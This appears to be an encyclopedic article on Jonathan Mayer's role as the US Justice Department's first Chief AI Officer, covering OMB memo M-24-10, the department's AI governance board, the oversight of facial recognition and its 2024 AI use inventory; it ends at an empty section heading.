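# Jonathan Mayer as the US Justice Department's First Chief AI Officer

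## The appointment and the rules that required it

Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist and lawyer from Princeton University, became the first Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Justice in early 2024. The department prosecutes federal crimes, represents the United States in court and has four large law enforcement agencies, including the FBI. Each large federal agency has to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to coordinate and promote its use of artificial intelligence and manage the risks. According to Reuters' *US justice department names first AI officer* (2024), the department had never had an official whose job centred on AI.

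Attorney General Merrick Garland announced Mayer's appointment to two posts on 22 February 2024. The Justice Department's press release, *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer*, describes the duties of each. As Chief Science and Technology Advisor, Mayer was to advise Garland and other leaders on cybersecurity, AI and similar technical matters, and to help the department recruit technical staff. This post was in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops the department's main policy initiatives and was then building a team of technology experts. As Chief AI Officer, Mayer was to work on AI across the department and with other agencies, and to lead the department's new Emerging Technology Board (ETB), its internal board for AI and other new technology.

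Garland tied only the CAIO post to a White House requirement. The White House later gave the CAIO specific powers and deadlines, while the advisor's post remained advisory.

### The order of events

The requirement goes back to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies operate, 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. The guidance had to require each agency to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) within 60 days of its release. OMB (2023) published a draft for public comment on 1 November.

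The Justice Department made the appointment before the rules were final. Mayer started work at the end of January and committed to at least 12 months, according to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser*. On 14 February Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general and the department's second-ranking official, gave a speech on AI at the University of Oxford. In the prepared text, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, she said the department had appointed its first CAIO the month before, but did not name the person. Garland announced the appointment eight days later.

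OMB issued the final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March, the last day the order allowed. This memorandum, numbered M-24-10, gave agencies until 27 May to name a CAIO. FedScoop's *DOJ picks Princeton computer scientist as its chief AI officer* (2024) reported in February that the appointment satisfied the executive order. That is right in substance, but the department acted about four months before any deadline that applied to it, and before the final description of the job had been published. The memorandum required agencies that already had a CAIO to consider whether that person needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else.

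### Mayer's career and research

Mayer graduated from Princeton in 2009, then earned a law degree (2013) and a doctorate in computer science (2018) at Stanford. While studying, he spent a year as a technology advisor at the California Department of Justice from 2011 to 2012, according to Jose Rascon, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk. From November 2015 to March 2017, he was chief technologist of the Enforcement Bureau at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast companies. He next advised then-Senator Kamala Harris on technology for about a year, and he joined the Princeton faculty in 2018. Some coverage of the appointment led with the Harris connection, including Wallace's (2024) Fox News article, *Justice Department taps former Kamala Harris adviser as 1st-ever artificial intelligence officer*.

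Much of Mayer's research concerns what the government can learn about people through technology, and under what legal limits. One study examined telephone metadata, which includes the numbers, times and lengths of calls and texts but not their content. US law made metadata easier for agencies to obtain than content, partly on the assumption that it reveals little sensitive information. Patrick Mutchler, John Mitchell and Mayer tested this assumption with a smartphone app that collected the logs of more than 800 volunteers, covering over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports that the researchers inferred a probable cardiac arrhythmia from one volunteer's calls to a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device. Another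 volunteer's calls to a firearms dealer and a manufacturer's support line led them to infer that the person probably owned a semiautomatic rifle.

National Security Agency analysts could examine the records of anyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and the people in contact with them. The researchers also estimated that a search starting from a single phone could reach roughly 25,000 people this way. They extrapolated this number from volunteers' data rather than counting from the agency's own files, and they based the medical and firearms inferences on a small selection of participants. But a few good examples are enough to undermine the legal assumption that such inferences should not be possible at all.

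A second study, *Government Hacking* (2018), bears more directly on the Justice Department. Published in the *Yale Law Journal*, it examines how federal investigators use malware to break into suspects' computers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, but judges disagreed over whether it applies when no officer physically touches the machine. About half of courts had concluded that government malware does not necessarily raise a constitutional privacy question, according to a summary from Princeton University. Mayer analysed hacking as a sequence of technical steps and argued that it is always a search, so investigators presumptively need a warrant. Mayer also reviewed unsealed court filings and found that the government had a "spotty compliance record" with the procedural rules, which cover matters such as probable cause, the proper court and notice to the person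 searched. Mayer did not oppose government hacking, and in a footnote described it as a potentially "legitimate and effective law enforcement technique".

Mayer continued to work on the subject at Princeton. *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) deals with the surveillance of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which also collects communications of people inside the United States. The paper presents cryptographic methods for estimating how often this happens while protecting the privacy of the data. Garland had therefore picked someone who knew police and intelligence technology in detail and had criticised in print how the department's own investigators followed the rules.

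### AI already in use at the department

Monaco said at Oxford that the department already used AI to classify opioids and other drugs and trace their source, to help sort the more than one million tips that the public sends the FBI each year, and to organise large volumes of evidence in major cases, including the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

FedScoop counted 15 entries in the public inventory at the time of the appointment, including machine translation for the FBI, speech transcription for the department's inspector general and gunshot detection for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Another entry listed the FBI as being in the "initiation" phase of using Amazon Rekognition, which analyses images and video. Rekognition can recognise faces, and Amazon had earlier declared a moratorium on police use of it. Neither Amazon nor the department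 would confirm whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition function.

Monaco told the Oxford audience that new rules would require the department to test AI systems rigorously and assess their fairness, accuracy and safety before using them to help identify suspects or support sentencing decisions. M-24-10 then set out the specific requirements.

### What M-24-10 required

M-24-10 covered the government's own use of AI and did not regulate private companies. It applied until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. It defined AI broadly, with no system too simple to count. The main exception was software that only follows rules written by people or exactly repeats an observed practice. The memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to apply its main safeguards.

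OMB made the CAIO primarily responsible, on behalf of the agency's head, for carrying all this out. The CAIO had to be a senior executive or the equivalent, with expertise in AI and enough seniority to deal regularly with the agency's second-in-command. The job's 21 listed duties included advising the agency's leaders on AI, writing the compliance plan and the AI strategy, and telling the finance and personnel chiefs what money and skills the work would take. The CAIO also had to promote AI, including by finding good uses for it and removing obstacles to them. To manage risk, the CAIO had to run a programme for identifying dangerous uses and set up controls to stop the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

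Large agencies also had to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent had to chair it, with the CAIO as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Its members had to include the senior officials for cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, procurement, budget and legal affairs, among others, as well as people from the offices that used AI.

The most visible product for the public was the use case inventory, a list of the ways an agency uses AI. Each agency had to update its list at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. From 2024, agencies also had to mark the uses that affected rights or safety, and report the risks and how they were addressing them. If law or policy kept a use off the list, the agency still had to publish aggregate figures.

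The rules required stricter safeguards for two kinds of AI, *rights-impacting* and *safety-impacting*. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, liberties or privacy, equal opportunity, or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

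To help agencies apply these definitions, OMB attached lists of purposes that it presumed to be covered. The law enforcement list covers much of the Justice Department's work, including identifying suspects, facial recognition and other biometric identification, forecasting crime, detecting gunshots, reading licence plates over time, monitoring social media and prisons, analysing forensic evidence, and decisions on sentencing, parole or bail. It also includes hacking during investigations, the subject of Mayer's 2018 article.

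The presumption was broader than the definition. It applied where AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and a tool can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, as when an investigator treats a face match as one lead among several. The CAIO could therefore decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but only with a documented risk assessment of that system in its particular setting.

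**The minimum practices.** Nine safeguards applied to both kinds of AI. An agency had to complete three of them before using a system:

- *Impact assessment.* The agency set out the purpose and expected benefit, the risks and who would bear them, and the origin and quality of the data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, it was not to use the AI.
- *Real-world testing.* Test conditions had to mirror actual use as closely as possible. An agency without access to a vendor's code or data could query the system and study its answers.
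- *Independent evaluation.* The CAIO, an oversight board or another suitable office checked the assessment and the test results. The reviewers could not have been directly involved in developing the system.

The other six applied for as long as the system was in use. The agency had to monitor the system's performance and effects, and have people review its risks at least once a year and after any significant change, with new testing each time. It had to reduce new risks as they appeared, or stop using the AI if it could not. It had to train operators, partly to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The agency also had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without extra human oversight, and describe the system in plain language in the inventory.

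Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI. Before using a system, an agency had to check whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It also had to consult affected communities and take their feedback into account. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, let them appeal to a person, and let them opt out in favour of a human alternative where practicable.

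Several of these requirements had exceptions for law enforcement. Agencies did not have to consult the target of an investigation and could ask a representative group instead. They could delay notice during an active investigation, perhaps until shortly before trial. They did not have to offer an opt-out where the AI was used solely to conduct a criminal investigation. Testing, independent review and the checks for discrimination had no comparable exception, so they mattered more in practice for the Justice Department.

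An agency that could not meet a required practice had to stop using the AI system unless it obtained a waiver or an extension. A *waiver* excused a particular system from one or more practices. The CAIO could grant one after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The CAIO could not delegate this power, had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and could revoke a waiver at any time. An *extension* came from OMB, gave the agency up to one more year to comply and could not be renewed. The agency had to explain why it could not comply, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime and how it would eventually meet the rules.

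Without either, the agency had to stop using the system by 1 December 2024 and keep it off until it complied. There were narrow exceptions for trying out a product before a purchase and for the testing that the rules themselves demanded. The full timetable, counted from 28 March 2024, ran as follows:

| Deadline | What a large agency had to do |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | Name a CAIO and convene a governance board |
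| 24 September 2024 | Publish a compliance plan, with a new one every two years until 2036 |
| Before 15 October 2024 | Ask OMB for any extensions |
| 1 December 2024 | Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI; certify any waivers and any decisions that a listed use was not covered, and publish a summary of them |
| 28 March 2025 | Publish an AI strategy |
| Every year | Update the use case inventory |

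In practice, the October deadline was the tightest. Agencies had about six and a half months to find their rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems, work out which would miss the December deadline, and write a justification for each one they wanted to keep running under an extension.

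## What the Chief AI Officer and the Emerging Technology Board could decide

M-24-10 gave the CAIO duties and powers but left each agency to design its own procedure for using them. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (October 2024) gives the fullest description for Mayer's post. Much of it is in the future tense, because the department was still building the assessment and testing programmes that the main decisions depended on. The plan is therefore good evidence of the powers the department meant its CAIO to have, but weak evidence of how anyone used them.

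### The board

Monaco announced the Emerging Technology Board in late 2023 at an IBM security conference in New York, before the department had a CAIO to run it. According to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to New York*, the board would "advise Department leadership on the ethical and lawful use of AI" and help the department's units share good practice. M-24-10 allowed an existing body to serve as the required governance board, so the department gave the ETB that role too. The department's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, a summary of Monaco's work from 2021 to 2025, describes a purpose well beyond advice, to "coordinate and govern" AI.

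Twenty components, as the department calls its units, had a seat:

- *Law enforcement and prisons:* the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Marshals Service, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, and the Bureau of Prisons.
- *Legal divisions:* Antitrust, Civil, Civil Rights, Criminal, National Security, and Environment and Natural Resources.
- *Coordination of prosecutors and task forces:* the executive offices for US attorneys and for organised crime drug enforcement task forces.
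- *Research and grants:* the National Institute of Justice and the Office of Justice Programs.
- *Management, policy and other offices:* the Justice Management Division (which includes the chief information officer), the Office of Legal Policy, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, the Office for Access to Justice and the Office of the Pardon Attorney.

The offices of the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General, Legislative Affairs and Public Affairs also regularly took part in meetings. The department's inspector general is on neither list, although OMB had told agencies to consider including theirs.

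The board had five goals: to enable the strategic use of new technology, help the department apply the law to it, keep the department's own use lawful and consistent with its values, coordinate policy under White House guidance, and provide leadership on technology and law inside and outside government. Members voted, represented their components and named staff to working groups on particular aspects of technology. One specific task of these groups was to check the components' inventory returns for gaps and inconsistencies. The board also oversaw the drafting of AI guidelines, according to remarks by Michelle Ramsden, a lawyer in the privacy office, in Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights*.

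Under M-24-10, an agency's deputy head was to chair the board with the CAIO as vice-chair, and OMB had told agencies not to reassign these roles. At the Justice Department, however, the CAIO chaired the board unless Monaco attended. This gave the CAIO more influence over the board than OMB had planned, but made the board a weaker check because the official who received its advice usually ran its meetings.

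### The Chief AI Officer's position

The CAIO reported directly to Deputy Attorney General Monaco but worked from the Office of Legal Policy and led its new team of technologists. The chief information officer, who was also the chief data officer, kept responsibility for IT and data. To stop a system, the CAIO would use the department's existing procedures for technology that broke privacy or IT rules.

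The Department of Justice's plan divides the work as follows:

| Question | Who contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Can the department leave a use off the individual inventory? | The board and the CAIO set the criteria | The CAIO certifies each omission |
| Does the use affect rights or safety? | The component gives its view; the board reviews it and advises | The CAIO |
| Does the use meet the minimum practices? | The component applies and documents them; the privacy office coordinates the impact assessment; the board and the privacy office check the work | The CAIO |
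| Can the use skip a practice? | The board advises | The CAIO, who reports any waiver to OMB |
| What happens to a use that does not comply and has no waiver? | IT and privacy staff have procedures for stopping it | The CAIO suspends deployment or orders termination |

The board could advise, question and check, but the main decisions about an individual system belonged to the CAIO.

### An illustration: facial recognition at the Marshals Service

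The US Marshals Service, which hunts fugitives, has had a contract for several years with Clearview AI, whose software compares a photograph with the faces in the company's database. The Marshals also use facial recognition in missing-child cases, other criminal investigations and protective work, and say they use it only to generate leads. The Clearview contract is used here to show how the procedure was meant to work, but the application of each step to it is hypothetical.

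The department already had an interim policy on facial recognition. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in September 2023 that three of the department's agencies had no facial recognition policy or guidance that addressed civil rights, and that a department-wide policy had been delayed. Officials had wanted to wait for work on police technology that Biden had ordered in 2022. One product of that order, the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) by DHS, DOJ and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did not appear until December 2024. The department issued its interim policy in December 2023 rather than wait for it.

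The Justice Department had not published its facial recognition policy by May 2024, but the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal agency, obtained it on request. The commission's report, *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), describes some of the terms. Investigators may not treat a match as a positive identification that justifies enforcement action by itself. Activity protected by the First Amendment, such as a peaceful protest, cannot be the sole basis for a search. The department's components must assess their systems for accuracy across demographic groups. Staff must complete training before they use or approve a system, and the training must cover prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence to the defence.

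The Marshals would report their use of Clearview to the department and say whether they thought it affected rights or safety. The board would compare the report with purchasing, IT and privacy records, so it should still find a contract that the Marshals forgot to mention. Searches without a contract are harder to find, because the Marshals can ask state and local agencies to run them, and local officers on their task forces may have access to other systems. GAO had earlier found that 13 of 14 federal agencies using facial recognition did not track their employees' use of state and commercial systems, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.

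**Classification.** The CAIO would probably classify the tool as rights-impacting. Under M-24-10 alone, the Marshals might have argued successfully that a lead is not "a principal basis" for an arrest. But the Department of Justice's plan is stricter. It treats a use for any purpose on OMB's lists as rights-impacting or safety-impacting unless unusual facts make it significantly less risky than a typical case. Using matches only as leads is normal practice at the department, so it would be hard to call unusual. If the CAIO decided that the tool was not rights-impacting, the CAIO would have to report that decision to OMB within 30 days.

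Witnesses before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights disagreed about how much protection the "lead" label gives. Clare Garvie of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said it was unclear what investigators meant by the word, and that they used it to justify not telling the defence about a search. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, argued that police also get leads from public appeals, anonymous tips and manual searches of arrest photographs, and have to confirm them in the same way. Parker's comparison is fair as long as investigators do confirm the match independently. If a match leads them to read weak evidence as confirmation, a wrong match can get through the later checks.

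**Impact assessment.** The privacy office would coordinate the assessment, using a process modelled on the department's existing privacy reviews. The Marshals would have to support the expected benefit with figures or a reasoned analysis. They might count the fugitives they had located through Clearview and estimate how many they would have found anyway. The commission heard several accounts of successful cases but found no comprehensive assessment of facial recognition's benefits to law enforcement. If the Marshals could not obtain Clearview's data, M-24-10 allowed them to rely on the company's description of it.

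**Real-world testing**

Clearview's chief executive told the commission that the company's algorithm had found the right face among 12 million photographs 99.85% of the time. The figure comes from laboratory tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, compared NIST's test to running a racing car's engine outside the car. Police often search with worse pictures, such as stills from security cameras.

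The Marshals could run a more realistic test without seeing Clearview's code. They could submit poor-quality photographs of people they had already identified, then count the correct and false matches for each demographic group. The groups matter because a 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found that false matches could be 100 times as common for people from some countries as for others, although the algorithms varied widely. The test should also include the staff who choose among the results. In a 2015 experiment cited by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, reviewers without specialised training made the wrong decision about half the time. The Marshals required about four hours of training from Clearview, but it gave an overview of the software's functions, so completing it would not show how well staff compare faces.

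**Consultation and notice.** The department planned regular events where outside groups could comment on particular kinds of AI, including facial recognition. The Marshals could use these events to consult a representative group without alerting the people they were looking for. The public would learn about the tool from its inventory entry. According to the Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024), that would be a real change, because most earlier information about federal use of such tools came from journalists and the companies themselves.

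If the assessment and tests were satisfactory, the CAIO could permit the use. If the Marshals only needed more time, the right course was an extension from OMB. They could seek a waiver if, for example, they believed that stopping searches for missing children until the tests were finished would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The department had no criteria of its own beyond OMB's, so the outcome would depend largely on what the CAIO judged "unacceptable". The CAIO would have to record the reasons, and the department said it intended to use waivers as little as possible.

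Without a waiver or an extension, the CAIO would order the Marshals to stop using Clearview, since it was already in operation. For a new product, the order would suspend deployment. Ending the Marshals' own access would be easy. They had already asked the company to suspend unneeded accounts, which reduced the number from 103 to three, and four people had access in July 2024. But an order that covered only the Clearview contract would not stop searches made through state and local agencies.

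### Limits on these powers

Attorney General Garland or Deputy Attorney General Monaco could overrule the CAIO, even on the classifications and waivers that the CAIO could not delegate. The Department of Justice's plan makes the determinations of the CAIO and the board subject to two general provisions on authority in the department. 28 U.S.C. § 509 vests almost all the functions of the department's officers and employees in the Attorney General, and 28 C.F.R. § 0.15(a) allows the Deputy Attorney General to exercise the Attorney General's powers unless the law requires the Attorney General to act personally.

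This is normal for a subordinate official, and OMB had made the head of each agency responsible for compliance. But it meant that an order to stop a tool depended on Monaco's or Garland's support. The plan had no separate procedure for settling the dispute if the head of a large component objected. People outside the department had little leverage because M-24-10 created no rights for the public.

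The department also knew little about the systems it was supposed to judge, because most were commercial products and it generally had no access to their code, models or data. Querying a product can reveal how often it fails, but may not show why, or whether an update has changed it. The board planned to consider how to obtain more access through future purchases.

Some AI could bypass the process. FBI staff told auditors that vendors may build AI into a product without disclosing it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The FBI could be certain only if it received a full list of the software's parts, which vendors rarely supplied. A Justice Department component cannot report AI it does not know it is using, and the board might not find it by reviewing purchasing records.

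Testing every high-risk system takes technical staff, and the department had too few. The CAIO told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that recruiting and keeping such people was the department's biggest challenge in adopting AI. The department paid far less than comparable private jobs. The CAIO said that government lawyers gain experience they cannot get elsewhere, but that everyday IT work does not have that appeal.

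The Department of Justice's compliance plan attributes the shortage to limited resources and the hiring powers then available, and mentions efforts to gain new powers and simplify existing ones. The CAIO gave the auditors a somewhat different explanation, saying that the department had not used powers it already had, and pointed to agencies that had set up a separate pay scale for cybersecurity jobs. If the CAIO was right, the department could have eased part of the shortage without waiting for Congress.

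The DEA had its own Emerging Technology Board, and the FBI had its own chief AI officer and an AI Ethics Council, which approved or rejected uses of AI by majority vote. Under the department's plan, such bodies "inform but do not displace" department-wide governance, so the FBI council's approval would not bind the department's chief AI officer.

The FBI's legal position was less clear. FBI officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the whole FBI belongs to the intelligence community, which did not have to apply the minimum practices. But OMB defined the intelligence community by citing a statute that covers only the FBI's "intelligence elements", which suggests a narrower exemption. The officials also said that the FBI's policies applied to all its AI and aimed at the highest standard of compliance. The department's plan contains no general exemption for the FBI. The disagreement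 would matter most if the CAIO tried to stop an FBI tool and the FBI denied that OMB's rules applied to it.

The council's reviews also caused delays. It approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, after an average wait of 40 days. In 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews while it adapted to new rules, including M-24-10, and approved only one use in the first seven months. By July, 17 uses had been waiting an average of 173 days. In October the department's plan listed the council as an additional resource for checking compliance, but the FBI did not intend to resume normal reviews until January 2025.

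## What the department did to comply in 2024

The department met the first requirements of M-24-10 early, since it already had a chief AI officer and a governance board when OMB issued the memorandum. It then had to publish several documents and apply safeguards to AI in every component. It was late with the documents and has published almost nothing about the safeguards.

| Duty under M-24-10 | Due | What the department did |
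|---|---|---|
| Name a CAIO and convene a board | 27 May 2024 | Had both by February |
| Publish a compliance plan | 24 September 2024 | Published it in October |
| Ask OMB for any extensions | Before 15 October 2024 | Expected to ask; no request or approval is public |
| Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI | 1 December 2024 | Planned to finish in 2025; no results are public |
| Publish the 2024 inventory | 16 December 2024 | Was on OMB's combined list by 23 January 2025, but apparently not on 16 December |

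### The compliance plan

The day after the plan was due, the department said it would post it soon, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. The published version is dated October 2024. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, found that by 20 October all 24 major agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act had published plans, 19 of them on time. The Justice Department must have been one of the five that were late. Its delay was a small failure by past standards, because only five of 40 agencies had published the AI plans that a 2019 executive order called for.

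The Stanford study's main findings are about the whole government, but one probably refers to Mayer. The study found only one agency that had brought in a CAIO from outside government.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, was more critical. Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, reviewed 31 plans for EPIC and complained that many repeated OMB's requirements without explaining how the agency would apply them to the AI it used. The review included the Justice Department's plan but did not discuss it individually. The criticism applies only partly to that plan, because the department set dates and assigned each decision to an office, which is more than some agencies did. But the plan did not name any AI system the department used.

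Tobin-Miyaji also objected that agencies wanted to hire people to build AI but neglected the skills needed to oversee it. This criticism applies less to the Justice Department, whose Civil Rights Division had just appointed its first chief technologist to work on bias and discrimination in AI.

In its plan, the Department of Justice aimed to complete impact assessments for "prioritized" uses in 2024 and for all rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses in 2025. The plan does not specify which uses had priority. The department also aimed to run pilot tests on selected uses in 2024 and test the rest in 2025. M-24-10 required both steps for every covered use by 1 December 2024, so the department expected to need extensions. These would run out by 1 December 2025, a month before the end of the department's target year.

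The department also had a separate AI strategy from 2020. In a report on the department's main management challenges, the inspector general noted that this was still its latest public strategy, according to CDO Magazine's *OIG Flags US Justice Department's Outdated AI Strategy* (2024). The inspector general acknowledged the hiring of a CAIO but warned that the department "cannot afford to be reactive" to the risks of AI. Unlike the Stanford and EPIC reviews, this report covered only the Justice Department. The article includes no reply from the department.

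M-24-10 did not require a new strategy until 28 March 2025, so the department had not broken that rule. But the 2020 document assigned AI responsibilities to components before the CAIO's post or the board existed, so it was a poor guide to who now made the decisions. Department spokesperson Wyn Hornbuckle said in January 2024 that the board would monitor progress on the AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

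### The December deadline for safeguards

Most agencies that used high-risk AI needed more time to comply. By 16 December 2024, agencies had reported 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, and OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing new risks and for impact assessments. In deciding whether to grant extensions, OMB considered agencies' reasons, their plans for limiting risk in the meantime and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

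These figures almost certainly leave out the Justice Department. By 23 January 2025 the government-wide total had risen from 227 to 351, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The increase of 124 is exactly the number of such uses that the Justice Department reported. *AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer (Martorana, 2025), also uses the December data. It lists the four agencies that together accounted for half of all uses, and the Justice Department is not among them, although its full list would have put it second. It also reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, but these figures have the same gap, so they are not evidence that the Justice Department had completed its own.

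No extension, waiver, completed impact assessment or termination at the department has been made public. The department had promised in its plan to report waivers and document its safeguards publicly "to the greatest extent possible". When it published the inventory, it said that information on risk mitigation would follow.

A year later, FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticising the department for a "complete lack of any reporting" on risk management in two successive inventories. The department did not respond before publication. It may have completed some assessments without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check.

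The Marshals Service listed Clearview AI in the 2024 inventory and was still using it when the department compiled the next one. If the chief AI officer classified the tool as rights-impacting, an extension is the most likely explanation for its continued use, but nothing public confirms one.

### How the department made the 2024 inventory

The department changed its method for the 2024 inventory. It designed a standard form with instructions, and its leaders sent a memorandum to the head of every component. Staff then met component representatives in focus groups to answer questions, and put the replies into a new database. Board members and an AI working group reviewed and consolidated the entries with the Chief AI Officer.

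All 42 components replied to the survey, according to DOJ's *AI Inventory* web page, which presents the results. The survey therefore covered many more components than the 20 with seats on the board.

The FBI collected its information in three rounds, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. In March 2024 it asked its offices about computer vision, software that recognises objects or people in images. In August it asked about all other AI. In November it followed up by sending OMB's detailed questionnaire to the people responsible for the systems it had found. This was the FBI's first attempt to cover all its AI, including national security systems, although agencies did not have to list those publicly. The FBI had 19 entries in the department's public list.

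### What the numbers mean

The department reported 241 entries in its 2024 inventory, which it called a 1,507% increase on 2023. The percentage is consistent with its 2023 inventory, which has 15 entries.

In February 2026, FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the department had only four uses "just two years ago", which seems to conflict with these figures. Four is correct for an earlier list, because GAO counted four uses for the 2022 fiscal year and DOJ's inventory from that period has four entries.

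The other difference is a single entry. OMB's combined data and DOJ's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) both give the department 240 uses, but the report also repeats the 1,507% figure. Growth from 15 to 240 would be exactly 1,500%, so the department must have calculated the percentage from 241. It has not explained the missing entry.

Both totals count entries rather than AI systems. The department could combine several components' uses of a commercial product into one entry if they all used it for the same single purpose. It also consolidated its reporting of litigation software, which may help explain why the Civil Division had only one entry in 2024, for a Salesforce product.

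The 2023 inventory gives a better idea of what individual tools do:

- *Drug Enforcement Administration:* statistical software estimates which region a heroin or cocaine sample came from and flags anomalies and uncertain results.
- *FBI:* a model scores calls and online tips by how likely they are to produce a lead. It also screens social media posts directed to the FBI, and only posts above a set score go forward for review.
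- *Tax Division:* a program searches documents for confidential communications between lawyers and clients, using keywords that the operator enters.

The FBI entry is the most consequential of these. The 2022 list described the algorithm only as moving urgent tips to the front of the queue for human review. The 2023 entry shows that the software also determines which social media posts reach that queue.

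The number of entries rose sixteenfold partly because the department reported some older tools for the first time, so the rise does not measure growth in its use of AI. The Marshals' contract with Clearview, for example, predated the 2024 inventory, the first to include it. Earlier reporting had also lagged behind use. The FBI began work on software for recognising objects in images and video in June 2014, but the software was missing from the 2022 inventory and first appeared in 2023. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) also kept M-24-10's broad definition of AI, which brought in simple tools. The department probably adopted some new tools in 2024 as well, but it has not published figures that separate them from newly reported older ones.

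### Sensitive uses

The best evidence that the department had previously under-reported its AI use comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) criticised the department's 2022 and 2023 lists for omitting facial recognition at the FBI, the DEA, the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The FBI had used it in criminal investigations for almost a decade. The lists also omitted licence plate readers.

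GAO had nonetheless found that the department met all the inventory requirements. When NAIAC's members asked why, GAO explained that the department had left these programmes out as "sensitive", a judgement the rules let it make without outside oversight. NAIAC argued that police may need to hide operational details, but that revealing a tool's existence rarely harms an investigation. It recommended a strong presumption of disclosure, with any exception approved by the CAIO and subject to oversight.

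In 2024, the CAIO had to certify each omission from the public inventory, and the department applied the standard it uses for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. It says it preferred to release part of an entry rather than withhold all of it. Agencies could also report details to OMB that they kept from the public, which allowed some outside scrutiny. The department had promised to publish its criteria for omissions with specific examples, but the inventory page has only a short general note.

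The FBI's list probably still had gaps. The bureau had long used facial recognition, but the three entries clearly labelled as facial recognition in its next inventory all had deployment dates in 2025.

### High-risk uses and litigation software

The department classified 124 of its 240 AI uses in OMB's data, or just over half, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, compared with about 12% at all other agencies combined. It accounted for more than a third of the 351 such uses across government, and only the Department of Veterans Affairs reported more, with 145.

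Much of the difference comes from the kind of work the department does, since OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting uses covers much of law enforcement. But the Department of Homeland Security also has large police agencies, and it put only 34 of its 183 uses in these categories. The Justice Department may have classified its tools more strictly, as its plan had indicated. Its high number could therefore reflect caution as well as greater risk, and it also meant the department had more assessments and tests to complete.

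The department had not settled how to classify litigation software, which many of its offices used. According to DOJ, staff used these tools in settings that affected people's rights, but the AI features and their purposes varied so much that some uses might not qualify as rights-impacting. The department had begun work on a common policy. Classification was difficult because one product could have a feature that sorts files and another that influences which evidence a lawyer reads. But M-24-10 had no separate category for undecided cases, and the deadline for safeguards had already passed.

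### The report on AI in criminal justice

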